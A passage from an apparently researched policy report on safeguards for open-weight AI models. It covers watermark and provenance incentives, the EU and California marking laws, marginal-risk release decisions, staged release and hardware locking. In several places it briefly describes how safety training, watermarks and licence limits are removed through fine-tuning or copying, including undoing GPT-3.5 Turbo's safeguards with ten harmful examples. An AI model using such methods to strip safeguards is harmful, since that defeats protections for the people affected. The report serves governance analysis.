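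But ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, so in practice the safeguard has to withstand the most capable person willing to share an altered version.

Concordia AI and Z.AI add that the largest models need so much computing that mainly well-resourced groups can fine-tune or even run them. This barrier weakens with time. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers also publish smaller models in compressed versions meant for ordinary computers, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. High running costs therefore protect against misuse of models at a given level of ability for a few years at most.

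The second premise holds for users who want the protection, like the hospital, and for people who might cause harm by accident, but not for the fraudster.

### Who has a reason to apply them?

The third premise is about incentives. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards of 16 open-weight model families for five kinds of safeguard. Ten were language models, each the most popular one released in 2025 by one of the ten organisations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face in October that year. The other six were image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes.

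| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video generators that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Model provenance | 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss had published tampering tests. None of the models' documents mentioned provenance, the only one of R Street's three tools on the list.

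Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard may exist even if the documents don't mention it. Their provenance category includes watermarks, ancestry tests and proofs of training, so an ordinary file signature might not count. For instance, IBM signs Granite models, but the survey records no mention of provenance for Granite 3.3. Several of the developers also offer separate guard models, which the survey left out because users can easily remove them. The survey is therefore good evidence that provenance was a low priority in late 2025, but it doesn't show that nobody worked on it.

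Incentives explain the low priority. Casper and colleagues note that private companies have little incentive to develop safeguards that a determined user can eventually remove. Adding a watermark to the weights also takes training time and slightly reduces text quality, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, such as the bank's customers. If only one developer adds a watermark, the fraudster can choose another developer's model, and so can any customer who doesn't want their text marked.

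A developer can also try to control use through the licence, for example by forbidding fraud. But people who modify a model and upload the result don't reliably carry over the original's use restrictions, according to *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, a May 2026 study by Xu, Ye and colleagues cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Someone who downloads the modified model may never learn that the restrictions existed.

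Even a restriction that everyone can read is hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Better documents would help honest developers keep track of the rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a framework of informational, normative and legal measures to do this, but acknowledges that these measures also need strong enforcement and technical means of detecting misuse.

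Hosting platforms have the most power after release, because they can refuse to distribute a file. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore want platforms and deploying companies to check identities and monitor use. But platforms have mixed motives, because their business depends on easy uploading and downloading. They also have limited capacity. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and Casper and colleagues report that platforms can struggle to find the models that break their own rules.

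### The European marking rules

A law can give providers the motive they lack to mark their systems' output. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty also applies to the many open-source systems that the Act exempts from other duties.

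The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems that were already on the market, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains.

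The duty to mark falls on the provider of an AI system, such as a chatbot. Weights alone are only a model, which becomes part of a system when someone adds the software people use. A company that builds a chatbot from published weights therefore has the duty, but a developer who publishes only the weights may not.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts led by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published the final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), in June. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate for showing compliance. The final version's requirements for open-weight developers are much lighter than those the same experts proposed six months earlier in *First Draft Code of Practice on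 Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025).

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in open weights | Developers "will" encode one during training | No separate measure for open weights; model developers are "encouraged" to add watermarks at the model level |
| Detector for the model's output | Required before the model goes on the market | Encouraged |
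| Detection that doesn't rely on marks | Required of model developers | Optional |
| Removal of marks by users | The terms or documentation must forbid it | For open-source licences, the documentation need only advise against removing metadata marks |

The final code uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" for voluntary ones. A developer can therefore sign it, publish open weights with no watermark and still meet its commitments for that model.

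There was a technical case for softening the draft. According to the draft's own glossary, a watermark in downloadable weights has "inherently limited" security because the key must be at least implicitly present in the model. The published tests also show that ordinary fine-tuning can erase much of the signal. A strict rule would have burdened developers with adding a watermark that many derivatives would soon lose. But the voluntary version doesn't solve the incentive problem, because a developer who adds a watermark still competes with others who don't.

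The final code requires signatories to digitally sign the metadata label on an image or video and keep the signing key secret. It makes an exception for situations such as local deployment, where the key may be impossible to protect. A user could extract a key stored on their own computer and sign false labels with it.

The law most affects inference services and companies that build products from open models. They can watermark the output themselves or rely on a mark that the developer built in, but they remain responsible if that mark doesn't work. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, expects many of them to need technical help from the model's supplier.

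The rules do little for the bank's customers. The code doesn't require watermarks on text shorter than about 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and many fraudulent messages are shorter than that. More importantly, fraudsters are already breaking the law, so they have no reason to obey a rule about watermarks.

### California's rules for licensees and hosting platforms

California also puts duties on businesses that license a system and websites that host it. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024. It requires providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce. The rule doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to the hospital's summaries or the fraudster's messages.

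A provider that licenses such a system must require by contract that the licensee keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This works well when the licensee is a known company with a contract. With public weights, the provider may not know who the licensees are, and a licensee who loses permission to use the model still has a copy of it.

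A second law, AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the start of these duties from January to August 2026. It also added a rule for websites that let people download a generative system's weights or source code. From 1 January 2027, such a site may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures.

The hosting rule comes closer than the European code to solving the incentive problem. If the main download sites refuse unmarked image generators, a developer who wants users has a reason to add a mark. But the rule only bars platforms from "knowingly" hosting unmarked generators. A platform that hosts millions of models can't test them all, and it may not know that a model it hasn't tested lacks marks. Files on other websites and on private computers would also stay in circulation.

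Together, these laws make the third premise more plausible for companies that serve the public, but they support it much less for weights that people run themselves.

### Is the remaining risk smaller than the cost of restriction?

Actual release decisions depend mostly on the final premise. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even a retrained version wasn't capable enough to reach its danger threshold. Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about Inkling. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions offered no more help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons than open models that people could already download. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

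Neither decision depended on the safeguards surviving. Judging a model with its safeguards removed is a sounder basis for release than the three tools provide, but it can justify release only while the model is too weak to be very dangerous, or no more dangerous than what is already available. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

Comparing a new model with existing ones measures its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. For example, existing open models can already write a convincing fake message from a bank, so withholding one more would hardly affect that kind of fraud. A model that could find serious software flaws much better than any earlier open model would add more risk.

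Small increases in danger can add up over successive releases. Suppose each new model may be at most 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available. After ten such releases, the danger could have grown by up to 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every release stayed within the limit. Concordia AI and Z.AI recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rivals would reveal the increase.

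Concordia AI and Z.AI also argue that a developer should set a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a closed one, because it can't control what people do with the model after release. They say the developer should assess the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, and compare this with society's ability to cope, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They give no formula for combining these factors, so the developer has to use its judgement.

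The comparison also includes the harms of restriction, which Gomes considers underestimated. Few countries have the computing power to train advanced models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries. China and the United States together had 49 regions with the graphics processors used for AI, while the rest of the world had 52. A government elsewhere can download an open model and adapt it to local languages and laws. Without one, it may have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company.

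Gomes expects that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, regulators would see less of what people do with AI.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites American prosecutors' account of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involves withheld weights. They also don't show that total harm rose, since a restriction that some people evade may still stop many others. The argument is strongest when a comparable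 model is already available from a less careful supplier, because then a restriction mostly changes where people get a model.

Gomes also points out that closed models can have the same weakness as open ones. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts the fine-tuned model can still screen the training examples before using them, monitor the model, and close the account.

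The benefits of open release are no easier to measure than the risks. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and inferred the models' value from research on other kinds of openness. One such study projected that open-source software would add about 2.2 percent to countries' economic output in the long run. That figure is a weak guide to the value of any one model, because open-source software became valuable over decades and its misuse raised different problems from misuse of AI models.

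Because there is so much uncertainty on both sides, the answer often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and they add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Gomes puts more of the burden on those who would restrict access, asking them to show that restrictions would reduce risk rather than move it elsewhere. Developers can easily provide the evidence Özcan and colleagues ask for when a model is weak. But few of the tools described so far would provide that evidence for a model well ahead of every other open one, because a determined user can remove or avoid them.

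### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages to delay the loss of control that comes with publishing its weights. Outsiders first use the model on the developer's computers, where filters, monitoring and account bans still work. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026, starting with its security partners, and cited the risk that people could use the model's abilities for harm as well as good. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

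Thinking Machines describes several possible stages, each with a different purpose:

- Selected defenders use the model early, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's machines to build tools such as filters.
- Vetted safety researchers study its weights and internal activity.
- The public uses a monitored version, which shows the company what kinds of misuse to expect.

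The company sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the intermediate stages, but its reasoning is sound. Customers can adapt a hosted model with their own data and training methods, and the company can still stop them if they misuse the model.

During these stages, the public would lose much of what makes open weights useful. The hospital would have to send patient notes to an outside company or wait. Users without a reliable internet connection couldn't run the model, and researchers outside the selected group couldn't inspect the weights. The developer would also decide who counts as a defender, which would give it the kind of power that open release is supposed to spread.

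If the last stage is full release, the developer loses control over access to the model. Staging then delays open access, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it. A software company that uses early access to repair its products is safer afterwards. But a fraudster may wait for the weights, and a three-month delay does not in itself make a bank's customers better at spotting fake messages.

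Staged release is only a delay unless the developer is willing to stop. Thinking Machines says a model need not reach the final stage, and Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend suspending release if a model crosses a danger threshold. For risks that are tolerable only with safeguards, they suggest keeping the model behind an API or limiting downloads to approved users. Approved downloads give users more privacy than an API, but a single approved user can leak the weights.

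There is still no agreed standard for when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines lists this among its unanswered questions, along with how to measure whether society is ready. A company under pressure from competitors could easily treat each stage as a formality.

### Binding the weights to hardware

A more ambitious idea is to release a model that runs only on approved hardware and software. The developer could encrypt the weights, and the user's chip would decrypt them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. Before the developer supplied the key, the chip would send a signed attestation identifying the hardware and the program running on it. The approved program could include a guardrail. If a user removed it, the program would fail the check, and the user would not receive the key needed to run the model.

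Hardware locking would make the filter, the monitor and the account ban partly enforceable on a private computer. Casper and colleagues discuss it and two related methods as possible steps before full release. Each makes the model less open in a different way.

| Method | What keeps the control point | What users give up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware locking | The model runs only on approved hardware | Free choice of machine, and free copying | Needs secure, specialised hardware |
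| Split model | Some layers stay on the developer's server | Offline use and independence from the developer | Delays, and attempts to reconstruct the missing layers |
| Encrypted model | Only the developer can prepare inputs for it | Use without the developer's permission | Works only for small models |

With a split model, the user's computer and the server have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer. Attackers might also train replacements for the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how many layers a developer would need to withhold to prevent this in a large model.

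The third method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Casper and colleagues report that current versions are practical for models with tens of millions of weights. The larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

Hardware locking is closer to practical use, but large models run on graphics processors, and most trusted execution environments are on ordinary processors. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics processors were about 12 times as fast on average. The protected environment ran a version with 1.5 billion weights at about 26 tokens per second, fast enough to read along with, but much larger models would be too slow.

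Gomes hopes that chip makers will build the necessary security into new AI chips, as the FlexHEG proposal recommends. Existing chips would stay in use for years without it, and the plan would need the cooperation of a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. To protect offline users, each chip could check its own licence, which would need renewal only occasionally. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop.

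The hospital might accept that arrangement because patient notes would stay in the building, but it would depend on whoever renewed the licence. If the supplier went out of business or a government imposed sanctions, doctors could lose a system they relied on.

Gomes presents hardware controls as a way to make openness safer, and proposes three initial rules. Chips would log large training runs, report regularly on whether they complied, and tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission. Gomes maintains that these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the third would, because open-weight release lets anyone copy a model and run it anywhere. Casper and colleagues say that models released under such controls are not open-weight in the usual sense.

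Hardware locking also has to succeed every time. If one person extracts the unlocked weights from one chip, that copy will run on any suitable machine, and others can share it like any open model. The method can't restrict models that are already public, because unencrypted copies of their weights are on computers around the world.
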